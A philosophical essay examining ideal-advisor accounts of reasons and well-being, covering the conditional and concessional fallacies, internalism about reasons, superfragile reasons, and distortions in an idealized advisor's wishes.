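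Requiring the advisor to hold a person's unmotivated desires fixed works less well when the mistake lies in one of those desires. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would fail. If she wants to marry him for its own sake rather than as a means to something else such as a happy home, her desire is unmotivated. Her advisor then has to hold it fixed, even though it depends on a false picture of what the marriage would be like.

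Tubert admits that unmotivated desires can rest on false beliefs, as when someone desires a round square because they believe one is possible. She replies that the advisor must still count the desire as part of the circumstances, but is unlikely to recommend acting on it because nothing could satisfy it. That reply doesn't help here, because the woman can marry him. Tubert could say that the woman also wants companionship and peace, and that these desires outweigh her wish to marry him. This would usually produce the right advice, but it still counts the mistaken wish in favour of the wedding, and a strong enough wish would outweigh the other desires. Or Tubert could say that the woman's underlying desire is for a happy marriage, and that she has chosen the wrong husband as a means to it. That may be true of many people, but our only reason for assuming it about this woman would be to save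 the theory.

Alma's wish to hit the winner raises a similar problem. It comes straight from anger and doesn't seem to rest on any other desire. If A+ must hold it fixed as a basis for advice, then Alma has some reason to hit the winner, though a weak one that other reasons easily defeat. Smith avoids this result because he thinks we can rightly imagine the desire away when we imagine Alma calm. Tubert's distinction is a good test for errors about means, but an advisor who uses it also needs a way to decide which unmotivated desires deserve weight, and Tubert doesn't supply one.

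Tastes that A doesn't yet have raise another question. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Should his ideal self want him to go? If the answer depends on David's present desires, Zhuang argues, it leaves out people who have never listened to music but would love it. It also makes David's good depend on his state of mind, whereas Railton wanted facts about a person's good to be independent of his opinions. If the answer depends on what David would enjoy after idealization, the festival may do nothing for David as he is, since he perhaps has no feeling for music.

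Railton can answer much of this. In Lonnie's case, he relies on facts about Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes as well as his existing ones. David's advisor can therefore ask whether David, as he is now, would come to enjoy the music if he went. The answer is a fact about David's psychology that he could easily be wrong about. If David would enjoy the evening only after years of imagined concerts, his advisor has no reason to send him. In a case like this, A+ should hold fixed A's capacity for enjoyment, and the things A currently likes best are often poor evidence of it.

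### The concessional fallacy

An advisor who takes A's faults as given may be too lenient about them. Southwood calls this the concessional fallacy. A theory commits it when it gives wrong verdicts about the actual world because its imagined circumstances are too similar to the actual ones, and so concede too much to them. The conditional fallacy arises instead from differences between the imagined and actual circumstances.

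Southwood worries about his own theory of morality, which defines wrongness by the code that perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by. These deliberators would probably agree to settle their conflicts through long, faultless discussion that included everyone. But we have deadlines and tend to give in to the loudest voice, so even trying to do this would often make things worse. Southwood therefore adopts an advice version of the theory, in which our ideal counterparts agree on principles to live by *insofar as* they have our characteristics and are in our circumstances. He makes the agreement conditional because nobody can decide for another person how to live. A person can, however, decide what she herself will do in a worse condition, such as take ibuprofen if she drinks too much on Saturday.

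Southwood's test case is giving to people in dire need. He leaves the required amount open, but suppose that affluent people ought to give 10 per cent of their income and that almost none of them do. Our ideal counterparts know that in our circumstances they would almost certainly not give 10 per cent. It seems strange to agree to do something you know you won't do, so they might settle on 2 per cent. The theory would then imply that our stinginess reduces what we owe to 2 per cent.

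Southwood replies that even if we won't do something, we might do it if we agreed to. He is very unlikely to read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because he finds them insufferably dull, but he might read them if he and others agreed on it and took the principle to heart. Similarly, the fact that people don't give 10 per cent now doesn't show that they wouldn't if they had really agreed to. Southwood thinks that the only things we would fail to do even then are things we are unable to do, such as bowling a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour. If we can't do something, it isn't true that we ought to do it.

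He also wants to explain why someone who gives 2 per cent does better than someone who gives nothing. Our ideal counterparts would agree on main principles and on backup principles for people who fail to follow them. Anyone who doesn't give 10 per cent should still give 2, and anyone who shouts at a spouse should apologize and be especially kind afterwards. Following a backup principle doesn't make the original failure acceptable.

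The reply is convincing about giving, because most people have never seriously decided to give 10 per cent, but it is less convincing as a general rule. A smoker who is able to quit may sincerely resolve to do so, try hard and still be likely to relapse. Southwood builds a disposition to try into the idea of taking a principle to heart, but that disposition may last only a week. If people can and ought to do some things that they probably wouldn't do even after agreeing to them, our ideal counterparts still have a reason to lower the standard.

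Southwood thinks Smith's original advice model escapes this version of the fallacy, because wanting is different from agreeing. Alma+ can rationally want Alma to give 10 per cent while knowing that she won't. This protects Smith's model from the charge of leniency, but it creates a problem in the squash example. If Alma+ can want Alma to do things that Alma won't do, then Alma+ can want her to walk over and politely shake hands, which is the best option open to Alma if she is able to do it. The advice to leave follows only if Alma+ has to choose between Alma leaving and Alma going over and doing whatever she would then do.

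### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, which Chung (2019) describes in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, raises the same choice. Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because nobody would review the book. So it seems that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept.

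Actualists and possibilists disagree about such cases. Actualists think whether you ought to do something depends on what would actually happen if you did it, including what you would freely choose to do later. Possibilists think it depends on the best you could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) introduces the dispute with an example in which you are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing you can do is go and be pleasant, but if you go, you will freely decide to get drunk and ruin the day for everyone. Possibilists think you should accept the invitation, while actualists think you should decline.

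In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism while insisting that no ethical theory should make it impossible for a person to do everything he ought to do. Their view seems to make this impossible for Procrastinate, since it implies both that he ought to say no and that he ought to say yes and then write. Their answer, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, so it would no longer be true that he ought to say no. He would then have done everything he ought to do.

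Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 because someone less suitable will write it, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If we ask Procrastinate's ideal self whether he should accept, the ideal self compares 0 with 6 and wants him to decline. If we ask what he should do over the coming month, the options include accepting and writing, which is the best at 10. Jackson and Pargetter accept both answers because the questions differ. The advice model needs the same distinction, since "what A+ would want A to do" is incomplete until we know which options A+ is choosing among.

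Tubert's proposal doesn't settle the matter, because her advisor holds fixed only what A is capable of, and Procrastinate is capable of writing the review. Nothing in her definition requires his advisor to consider that he won't. An advisor who ignores this could tell him to accept and write the review, and if he only accepts, the book goes unreviewed. An advisor who considers it will tell him to decline, but that makes allowance for a fault he could overcome. This problem doesn't arise for the squash player, who in Tubert's telling is *unable* to stop herself. With a 10 per cent chance of a handshake, it is less clear whether Alma can't control herself or merely won't.

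The answer that allows for his delays seems right for the invitation on his desk, because he has to reply today and won't review the book next month, despite his good intentions. As with Southwood's backup principles, he can be right to decline, given that he won't write the review, and still be at fault for being someone who won't write it.

But it would be strange to conclude that he really wants not to review the book. He may care about it a great deal and hate the way he puts things off. Alma had better leave the court, but she might want to lose gracefully. The advice that suits a person depends partly on what she cares about and partly on what she is likely to get wrong. A+ can combine the two if the question is only what A should do next, but anyone who uses A+'s advice to define what A really wants has to separate them, perhaps by also asking what A+ would want A to do if A could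 be relied on to follow through.

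## Whether advice still connects with the person's own motivation

The advice model recommends better actions than the example model, but it may lose part of what made idealized selves attractive. Philosophers started from a person's own wants, rather than a list of things that are good for everybody, because they thought a person's good and reasons should be able to matter to that person. *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001) quotes Railton, who called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to imagine that a person's good might fail to engage him. On the example model, the connection is easy to see because whatever moves the idealized self, A+, would move the actual person, A, if he saw his situation clearly. On the advice model, A+ may want something for A that neither of them is moved to pursue.

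### The link Williams wanted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the ordinary link between reasons and motivation with an example in which Max and Caroline are deciding whether to eat at a restaurant. Caroline mentions its onion rings, and Max mentions the difficult parking. Both feel somewhat drawn by the onion rings and somewhat put off by the parking, which is an imperfect sign that these considerations are reasons.

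Williams made this ordinary link a requirement. If something is a reason for A to act, he argued, then A could act for that reason, and the reason would then explain what A did. By this test, the honour of Owen Wingrave's military family is not a reason for him to enlist, since it could not by itself explain anything he did, even if he enlisted.

How much Williams's requirement excludes depends on what "could" means. If "could" means only that A is able to do the thing, the requirement excludes very little, since Owen is able to enlist. It also excludes very little if "could" means that the consideration would move A to act in some possible situation, since, as Sobel points out, radical brain surgery could give someone an interest in counting blades of grass. The requirement excludes what Williams wanted to exclude only if A must also be deliberating soundly from his actual motives. But Sobel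 argues that the requirement is then the same as internalism about reasons, so Williams can't use it to argue for internalism.

Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) offers a reading of Williams that avoids this complaint. On this reading, Williams was analysing the concept of a reason, and held that believing something is a reason for you is the same as believing that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this analysis as the weakest point of the argument. Perhaps a reason is instead an explanation of why an action would be a good thing to do, and such an explanation need not mention anyone's motivation.

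### Johnson's dilemma

Robert Johnson argued in 1997 that the advice model breaks the link internalism makes between reasons and motivation, and connects reasons with advice instead. His complaint, which Tubert quotes at length, is about the kind of desire A+ has. Suppose A+ wants A to go to the library and look something up. A+ has no wish to go there herself, and A may not want to go either. Johnson calls A+'s desire an "advising" desire, and her having it doesn't imply that anyone wants to go to the library.

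Smith could restore the link by adding that a rational A would be moved to do what A+ recommends. But asking what would move a rational A returns us to the example model. Johnson thought the example model could easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that Smith had really proposed an unambitious conception of practical rationality. In the squash example, the ideal might be a player who is still furious but has enough sense to leave the court, and the actual player could safely follow that example.

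In 1999 Johnson extended the complaint to other versions of internalism. He argued that attempts to avoid the conditional fallacy had left reasons without a proper connection to possible explanations of action.

Johnson is right about Smith's formula, which doesn't mention what moves A. His claim that restoring the link to motivation always brings back the example model is less convincing. Emma needs a pill to cure her unsound deliberation, but any version of her who deliberates soundly will refuse it. An advisor can still want the actual Emma to take the pill, and she might take it because she wants to be cured. If her case is coherent, advice can connect with a person's motivation even when that person has no rational example to follow.

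In Kate Manne's account, the advisor talks to A, which restores the link between advice and A's motivation in another way. As Brunero explains in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Manne argues that A would recognize any genuine reason as one by the end of the conversation, and that recognizing a reason involves being motivated by it. The motivation is now A's own, but the conversation can change A, as it did the lonely Ms. Introvert.

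Hyun also doubts that the close connection between reasons and reasoning with people supports Manne's definition. Perhaps reasoning with someone means helping her recognize something as a reason. If so, good advice depends on reasons, and we can't define reasons by what a good advisor would say.

### Reasons that disappear when a person is idealized

Sobel independently reached a conclusion close to Johnson's, having read Johnson's 1999 paper too late to discuss it. But Johnson kept internalism and rejected the advice model, and Sobel did the opposite.

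Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if A has it and A+ lacks it. A's reason to look something up is fragile, because A+ already knows the answer. Sobel suspects that such reasons are common, since turning an ordinary person into an ideal advisor takes extreme changes. A reason is *superfragile* if nobody could have it and be moved by it at the same time. This happens when a person can't appreciate what makes an action worthwhile without losing the reason to do it.

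Sobel's example is a food with a distinctive taste. Anyone who has tasted it is glad they did but doesn't want to taste it again. They would recommend it to a version of themselves who hadn't tried it. But Sobel holds that considering the taste itself could never move anyone to try the food, whether or not they knew what it was like. He says only that this might be a superfragile reason.

The argument applies to Williams's requirement that a reason be able to explain someone's action. Suppose A+ recommends an action to A because of some consideration that A doesn't know about. The consideration can't explain what A does, because he is unaware of it. A+ knows about it, but she doesn't need to perform the action and isn't moved to. So A may have a reason to act that couldn't explain the action of any version of him.

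Sobel distinguishes reasons from rationality to answer the possible objection that A can't have a reason he knows nothing about. Whether it is rational for someone to do something depends on the information he has or could reasonably be expected to get. But people also say "I had a reason all along and didn't realize it", and Williams was trying to capture this sense of having a reason. Facts hidden from A can therefore give him reasons, which makes fragile reasons more likely.

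Sobel gives up internalism but still holds that A's reasons depend on A's motives. He denies only that each reason must be able to move A, so he need not accept that family honour gives Owen a reason to enlist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between theories that require A to be able to be moved to act and theories that require A to have a desire or similar state that the action would serve. A person can have such a desire without knowing that the action would serve it.

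### What would refute internalism

Teresa Robertson replied in 2003 by asking exactly what a counterexample to internalism would have to show. Let C be a consideration, P the claim that C gives A a reason to do something, and Q the claim that A does it because C moves him, while deliberating soundly from his actual motives. Writing ◇ for "it is possible that", internalism has the form

P → ◇Q.

A counterexample needs a case in which P is true and Q is impossible. It is not enough that nothing moves A now, or that A+ no longer has the reason.

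Fragile reasons don't in general meet this standard. In the library case, A could notice his ignorance and go to the library because of it. Robertson also questions why an ideal advisor has to know everything. An advisor might see that A doesn't know something without knowing it either.

Sobel's food example fails as a counterexample because he hasn't shown that the same consideration both gives A a reason and can't move him. A has never tasted the food and isn't considering its taste, so considering its taste can't be what gives him a reason. Better candidates for the reason are that he will be glad to have tasted the food and that it has a singular taste he has never experienced. He could learn either fact and try the food because of it.

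One could try to rescue the example by stipulating that only tasting the food can reveal that its taste is singular. Robertson replies that we can't simply stipulate what is possible. She is more sympathetic to a suggestion she remembers hearing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that perhaps only raising a child can show someone that doing so is valuable. But she thinks this isn't strictly true either.

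Her final argument grants that superfragile reasons exist. For a superfragile reason, no possible situation contains both the reason (P) and the motivation (Q), so ¬◇(P ∧ Q). That doesn't mean Q is impossible. Robertson compares this to a table made with a certain nail. Some philosophers hold that the carpenter could have made the same table with a different nail instead. The table couldn't have had both origins, but it doesn't follow that it had to have the one it has. Internalism is likewise safe if the possibilities are as follows.

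| | C gives A a reason | C moves A after sound deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | Yes | No |
| Another possible situation | No | Yes |

No row contains two yeses, so the reason is superfragile. But A could still be moved by C, as internalism requires.

Robertson is right about the logic, but the second row is odd because in it A has no false beliefs, reasons well from his own motives and acts because of C, yet C gives him no reason to act. Nothing similar is odd about a table made with a different nail. Most people who think that reasons depend on motives would deny that such a situation is possible. If they are right, Q can't be true in any situation unless P is true too. But a superfragile reason is one for which P and Q are never true together. Q would then be impossible, and since P is actually true, internalism would be false. A genuine superfragile reason would therefore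 seriously threaten internalism, but finding one is the harder task for Sobel. Williams could also escape the threat by allowing the second row, since he officially gives only a necessary condition for having a reason.

### First-hand experience and surprise parties

Sobel answered Robertson in the same issue of the journal with a more general account. According to Tubert, he holds that superfragile reasons can arise when a person needs first-hand experience to appreciate a consideration, but has lost the motivation to act on it by the time she has had that experience. Sobel can therefore reply to the suggestion that someone could just tell A about the food, because hearing that a taste is singular is not the same as appreciating it.

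Tubert replies that a person can become convinced that an experience is worth having without having had it, for example by hearing about it from someone she trusts. She can then be moved to seek it even if she doesn't know exactly what it is like. This seems right. A patient who takes a drug on her doctor's word takes it because it will help her, even if she has no idea how it works. Sobel would have to show that A must know what the food tastes like before its taste can count as his reason for trying it, which is a lot to require.

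Trusted testimony is less helpful when hearing it removes the reason. Simon Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, discusses two such examples, one of which is Mark Schroeder's case of Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. If friends are waiting to surprise him in the living room, he has a reason to go in. But if anyone tells him about the party, it will no longer surprise him and he won't want to go. No version of Nate can act on the reason that a surprise party is waiting for him, so this looks like the counterexample that Teresa Robertson asked for.

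In Elijah Millgram's example, Archie is so insensitive that he would upset people at a funeral, which gives him a reason to stay away. Millgram says that Archie is too insensitive to see this, and that if he could see it, he would be sensitive enough to attend without upsetting anyone. This seems hasty, because a tactless man can learn from his friends that he says the wrong things at funerals, and stay home for that reason, without becoming more tactful.

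Nate's case is harder to dismiss. A defender of internalism could say that the party is only a candidate for a reason and fails to be one because Nate couldn't act on it. Robertson thinks this reply is not entirely adequate, and he defends internalism by looking at how we distinguish reasons. He notes that several facts usually contribute to a single reason, and that we can state the same reason in more or less detail. A friend could tell Nate, "Go into the living room, you'll enjoy it," without spoiling the surprise, and Nate might well go. Nate can act on his reason if it is that he will enjoy himself, but not if it is the more specific fact that there is a surprise party. Whether his case refutes internalism therefore depends partly on how finely we divide reasons, which his love of surprise parties doesn't settle.

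### Tubert's explanation condition

Tubert thinks the advice model can keep its link with motivation if the advisor takes enough of A's psychology into account. On her version of Williams's requirement, a consideration gives A a reason to do something in his circumstances only if he could do it in those same circumstances because that consideration moves him. His circumstances include his unmotivated desires (those that don't rest on other desires) and his capacity to recognize and respond to considerations. Holding these fixed rules out the case in which brain surgery makes someone want to count grass.

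She gives the example of a person who wants to get to the beach quickly and doesn't know that the number 5 bus is the fastest way. Nothing moves this person to take the bus, but they already have the motive that would justify taking it, and that motive could move them to take it if they found out.

This is a good answer to Johnson. A+ deliberates soundly, while the motivation has to be possible for A as he actually is. The reason depends on A's motivation, but A doesn't have to copy anyone, so the account doesn't become the example model again. It also gives the right result for Emma, who could take the pill because it would cure her, much as a child takes medicine. Tubert's condition doesn't require her to deliberate soundly when she does.

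Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had used the advice model more broadly, holding that A can have a reason to do whatever A+ would want him to do. They called the reason external if A lacks the capacity to recognize and respond to it. Tubert argues that the model leaves no room for such external reasons. In her view, an advisor who allows for an angry player's temper should also allow for A's inability to respond to a consideration. Just as we don't advise people to open their wings and fly to work, she says, we wouldn't advise them to act on considerations they couldn't respond to.

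But being unable to do something is different from being unable to do it for a particular reason. Nobody can fly to work by opening their wings, but the man who believes he is James Bond can walk into a psychiatrist's office even if he is unable to believe that he is deluded. His advisor has good reason to want him to go, and could look for another way to persuade him. Tubert accepts that on her account a consideration is not a reason for someone who could not recognize and respond to it in their circumstances. So if the man's delusion is complete, it gives him no reason to see a psychiatrist. This is awkward because philosophers turned to the advice model partly to explain reasons that people have only because they are not fully rational.

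Tubert could answer that the man has other reasons to go. He may be sleeping badly, or his wife may be worried about him, and these facts could move him. That will often be true. But if he sleeps well and lives alone, he has no reason to seek help, even though he needs it just as much.

The strength of Tubert's condition also depends on what it holds fixed. If it holds all of A's present beliefs fixed, A can have no reason that he hasn't already noticed, but if it holds none of his psychology fixed, almost anything could move him in some possible case. Tubert lets A learn new facts but not acquire new basic desires by surgery. This keeps advice connected to his motivation in ordinary cases such as the bus, but the connection is too weak for people whose failings prevent them from seeing why they need help.

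### Whose want is it?

A philosopher defining reasons can accept Sobel's conclusion that some reasons can't move the people who have them. A similar conclusion about wants is harder to accept. A mother may want her son to go to the dentist, and be right that he should, but that doesn't mean he wants to go. A+ has a better claim than the mother to speak for A, since she is a version of A and began with his concerns. But Johnson's observation still applies. A+ wants A to do something, and it doesn't follow that A wants to do it.

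A can want something, though, even if that very thing could never move him. Nate wants to be surprised, and the party in the living room would give him what he wants. We can say that he really wants the party, even though no version of him could go in because of it, since knowing about it would spoil the surprise. Similarly, the number 5 bus would take the person going to the beach where she wants to go, though she has never heard of it. In both cases the person already has a desire that moves them, and the advisor only knows what would satisfy it.

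Suppose a man has never been interested in new flavours. A+ has tried the unusual food, was glad he did, and recommends it to him. The man would be glad too, which is good evidence that trying it would be good for him. But trying it serves nothing he cares about now, unless we count his disposition to be glad afterwards as something he already wants. Counting it that way would erase the difference between what he wants and what he would come to like.

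Connie Rosati's proposal about welfare, which Sobel describes, could help here. It holds that something is good for a person only if it meets two conditions. First, she would care about it for her actual self if she were in some idealized condition. Second, in the best conditions for reflection that people can normally attain, she would care about the fact that she would have that idealized concern. Rosati calls this two-tier internalism, because the person's own concerns help determine which idealized self has authority over her.

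The test for wants is to tell the man what his better-informed self recommends and let him think it over calmly. If he becomes curious because he already wants to try things he would be glad to have tried, the recommendation connects with a motivation he already has. If he still doesn't care, the recommendation may be good advice, but it isn't a reason to say he wants the food.

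## Distortions that remain in the idealized advisor

On the advice model, a person, A, should do what A+, the idealized version of A, would want A to do in A's circumstances. A+'s want now concerns the right person, but she still forms it in an idealized state of mind. Idealization can therefore affect what she wants for A as well as what she wants for herself. If it does, the conditional fallacy recurs in what A+ wants for A.

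### Wanting something for someone else

A wish about another person isn't always a wish for that person's sake. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish serves his own goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Shemmer thinks A+ and A may be related in the same way, because idealization may have given them different goals. If A+ wanted leisure for himself and hard work for A, we would conclude that A+ has a perverse desire to see A suffer, not that hard work is good for A.

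Shemmer gives two more detailed cases. In one, A+ converts to a religion, which his information permits but doesn't require, and then wants A to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from A's point of view, even if someone told him that A+ wished it. In the other, A is gay, and A+ has come to find homosexuality disgusting after trying a heterosexual relationship for the first time. A+ knows that a heterosexual marriage would do nothing for A as he is, so he doesn't want A to have one. But he can't bear the thought of A keeping his present desires, and he wants A to start changing them.

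This A+ meets the advice model's requirements. He distinguishes A's circumstances from his own, allows for A's tastes, and forms a want about what A should do. But that want still comes from his own disgust, which is an effect of idealization on him, not a feature of A's options.

One could reply that a fully rational A+ would have no such feelings. Railton can't easily say this, because his A+ is perfectly rational only in choosing means to ends, and someone can be disgusted without choosing means badly. Smith can say this more easily because he thinks rationality requires certain ends, but only if his disputed argument for that view succeeds.

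### An advisor who looks down on ordinary life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's well-being by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. His objections concern how A+ could learn what A's possible lives would be like, and how learning this would affect A+.

Sobel relied on two claims: some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. So the idealized advisor, A+, can't just live all of A's possible lives in turn. By the hundredth, she would no longer know what it is like to be surprised or to do something for the first time. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out both claims on the forum LessWrong before defending a proposal for AI against them.

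Sobel thought the most plausible way round this was amnesia. A+ lives a life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But he objected that suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook formed by thousands of others, may be so unlike living it that A+ still can't judge it properly. He also objected that the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps any version of A similar enough to speak for A would go mad.

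A+'s outlook would also change over time, as anyone's does, so this year's A+ and next year's might give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires some way of weighing them against each other.

Sobel's last objection bears most directly on advice. After experiencing so much perfection, A+ might think A's life so limited that A would be better off dead. Many of us would judge our own lives similarly if we imagined them after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We would be thinking of how much we had lost, and might misjudge how good the remaining life was.

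Suppose A's life is worth 60, on a scale where death is 0. A+'s own life is worth 1,000, and the contrast makes her deduct 100 from any life A could lead. She then rates A's life at −40 and wants A dead. But because she deducts the same amount from each of A's possible lives, she still ranks them correctly against one another. If a change of career would raise A's life from 60 to 70, A+ sees a rise from −40 to −30 and recommends it. Her contempt distorts only her comparisons of A's possible lives with something she doesn't mark down, such as death.

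That is still enough to refute the definition. We can say that A+ is mistaken only because we gave A's life a score of 60 that doesn't depend on what A+ wants. If A's good simply is what A+ would want for A, there is no such score, and A really is better off dead. A defender could forbid A+ to compare any life with death, but then the definition couldn't settle what is good for a patient who is deciding whether to refuse treatment.

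In *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, Gwern dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphism. He also objects that Sobel's case depends on requiring A+ never to make a mistake. No agent who follows any moral theory could meet that standard, because there are questions about how things will turn out that no general method can answer. If we let A+ make mistakes, we can also let her have incomplete information, and then the amnesia is unnecessary.

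This is a good reply for someone who uses A+ as evidence of what is good for A, but it is less useful to someone who uses her to define it, because she then can't be mistaken about it. Gwern also reports a different reply, from Anton Tupa's 2006 doctoral thesis, that A+ could judge a life accurately from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. If this is right, A+ doesn't need to live thousands of lives and risk being changed by them, but we have to give up the idea that only someone who has tasted pineapple knows enough to judge it.

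Sobel continued to defend informed desires. His 2009 defence of idealization depends on A+ having an accurate view of what her options would be like, but his 1994 objections are reasons to doubt that anyone could get such a view of very different lives and still be recognizably the same person.

### Whether A has to listen

Even if A+ stays sane and doesn't despise A, A might ask why A+'s wishes should count for her. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based accounts of well-being is that the goals by which we judge a person's life mustn't be completely alien to her own. Connie Rosati, in the 1995 paper that Norlin reviewed, argued that full-information accounts can violate a requirement of this kind. She held that if something is good for A, learning that A would want it for herself under the right conditions should motivate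 her somewhat, even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to her.

In Norlin's example, from the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, a person, A, freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this makes them feel, her idealized self, A+, has to empathize with them. But if A has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic A+ wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

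A+'s reason for wanting A to be more tactful matters here. If A+ wants it because A will otherwise lose friends she values, A has a motive to listen, and A+ has only learned through empathy a fact that A missed. If A+ wants it for the friends' sake, A+ is in John's position with the dirty path, though her motive is kinder. Perhaps A ought to care about her friends' feelings, but A+'s new concern for them doesn't show that tact is good for A.

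A might also object that A+ isn't really her. Rosati was unsure how much weight to give this objection. Shemmer reports that she thought A+ needn't be the same person as A in the ordinary sense. It would be enough if the informed standpoint addressed the concerns that led A to look for a better view. But full information changes a personality so much that we can't be sure it won't introduce repugnant traits. An A who hates cruelty could reasonably ignore the advice of a cruel A+, however much A+ knew. So A needs to know what A+ is like before deferring to her, and has to judge that by her own standards.

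Rosati's second argument was that no single person could be A+. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone deciding whether to spend her life attending to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of character. An A+ who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no character of her own left with which to prefer one of them.

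Norlin objects that Rosati has shown only that such a person is very hard to imagine. That seems right, but the mere possibility of such a person wouldn't help much. If A+ keeps A's character, she may misjudge lives that A could enjoy only by becoming someone else. If she loses A's character, we have no reason to think A would endorse her preference. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which A+ knows *everything* about her options. Rosati might accept an account on which A+ needs to know only what A is capable of knowing.

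Rosati also complained that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replied in a master's thesis (1997) that a person's ideals are among her motives. If A often ignores people's feelings and wishes she didn't, A+ can use that wish to choose between the two lives. This reply works for people who have a relevant ideal, but A may never have asked herself whether she would like to be more sympathetic.

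### Making the advisor care

The natural remedy for these distortions is to require A+ to care about A. Kate Manne's advisor wishes A well, and Shemmer suspects that other defenders of the advice model assume the same without saying so. A caring A+ wouldn't want A to change his desires just to spare A+ disgust.

Shemmer replies that this addition makes a definition of well-being circular. A benevolent person tries to promote someone's well-being, so defining A's well-being by the wishes of a benevolent A+ uses the idea it was supposed to explain. One could try instead to describe the caring in purely psychological terms, for example by saying that A+ is upset when A suffers and delighted when A succeeds. But loving parents can feel all of this and still want the wrong things for their children. We would have to say which sort of caring leads to good advice, and it is hard to see how to do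 that without an independent idea of what is good for A.

Shemmer proposes requiring A+ to respect A's autonomy. A+ may want something for A only if she could justify it to A, or at least to someone A could reasonably trust. This rules out the religious conversion but allows the advice not to drink petrol, since A could check what is in the glass and already wants to stay alive.

But it also rules out some advice that seems good. Suppose A has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and likes it better. Shemmer argues that A+ can't justify recommending vanilla. Tasting vanilla caused A+ to prefer it, but A has no such preference, and vanilla isn't a means to anything A wants. If A+ says that A would get more pleasure from vanilla, she is relying on an idea that desire-based accounts were partly meant to explain. Shemmer concludes that the only coherent version of Railton's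 account conflicts with our ordinary judgments about well-being. We couldn't use it to conclude, for instance, that pineapple would be good for someone who has never wanted it.

Shemmer may be too strict about the ice cream. Most people want to eat things they would enjoy, and vanilla is a means to that. The appeal to enjoyment is circular only if we have to explain enjoyment in terms of desire. But even a theorist who can explain it another way must find an existing goal of A's behind every piece of advice, which gives A+ much less freedom than Railton intended.

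Benevolence causes a different problem in a definition of what A *wants*. The definition would no longer be circular, but it would give wrong answers, because a benevolent A+ wants what is good for A, and A may not want that at all. It would imply that Williams's man who needs medicine but doesn't care about his health wants the medicine. We could instead have A+ care about A getting what A wants, but then A's own wants would mostly determine what A+ wants for A.

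Steven Arkonovich reaches a similar conclusion about reasons for action. He compares ideal advisor accounts with deliberative accounts, such as Williams's, which tie a person's reasons to what she would be moved to do if she deliberated well. He defends deliberative accounts against critics who say they commit the conditional fallacy, and argues that ideal advisor accounts are prone to a closely related error. Ideal advisor accounts can avoid this error only by accepting the basic idea behind deliberative accounts. He concludes that they are neither substantially different from deliberative accounts nor substantially better.

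Shemmer's cases make the first half of this conclusion plausible. The natural way to exclude A+'s disgust is to say that A could never arrive at it by thinking well about what he himself cares about, which is the deliberative idea. Tubert's argument that the advice model leaves no room for external reasons also supports this half of the conclusion.

The claim that the advice model is no improvement is harder to accept. An angry squash player who asks what she would do if she deliberated perfectly may conclude that she would shake the winner's hand, but an onlooker can see that she should leave instead. Even if the standard for good advice comes from A's own motives, A may need a calmer A+ to apply it.

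### The drug test again

The advice model gets the wrong result about Ana even without these distortions. She has to choose between two drugs without knowing which one works for her. The right drug is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and a test that would identify the right one costs 1. The example model wrongly implied that she shouldn't take the test, and the advice model was supposed to correct this by relying on what her idealized self, Ana+, wants her to do. Suppose X is the right drug.

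| What Ana might do | Its value, given what Ana+ knows | Its expected value, given Ana's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take X | 10 | 5 |
| Test, then choose | 9 | 9 |
| Take Y | 0 | 5 |

Ana+ wants Ana to take X, so the advice model, taken literally, still doesn't recommend the test. Ana+ wants Ana to be cured with as little burden as possible, and she has no contempt for Ana and no strange new goals. But she ranks Ana's options using a fact that Ana doesn't have.

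Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case has the same structure but higher stakes. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) quotes it in full. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously give him the first drug.

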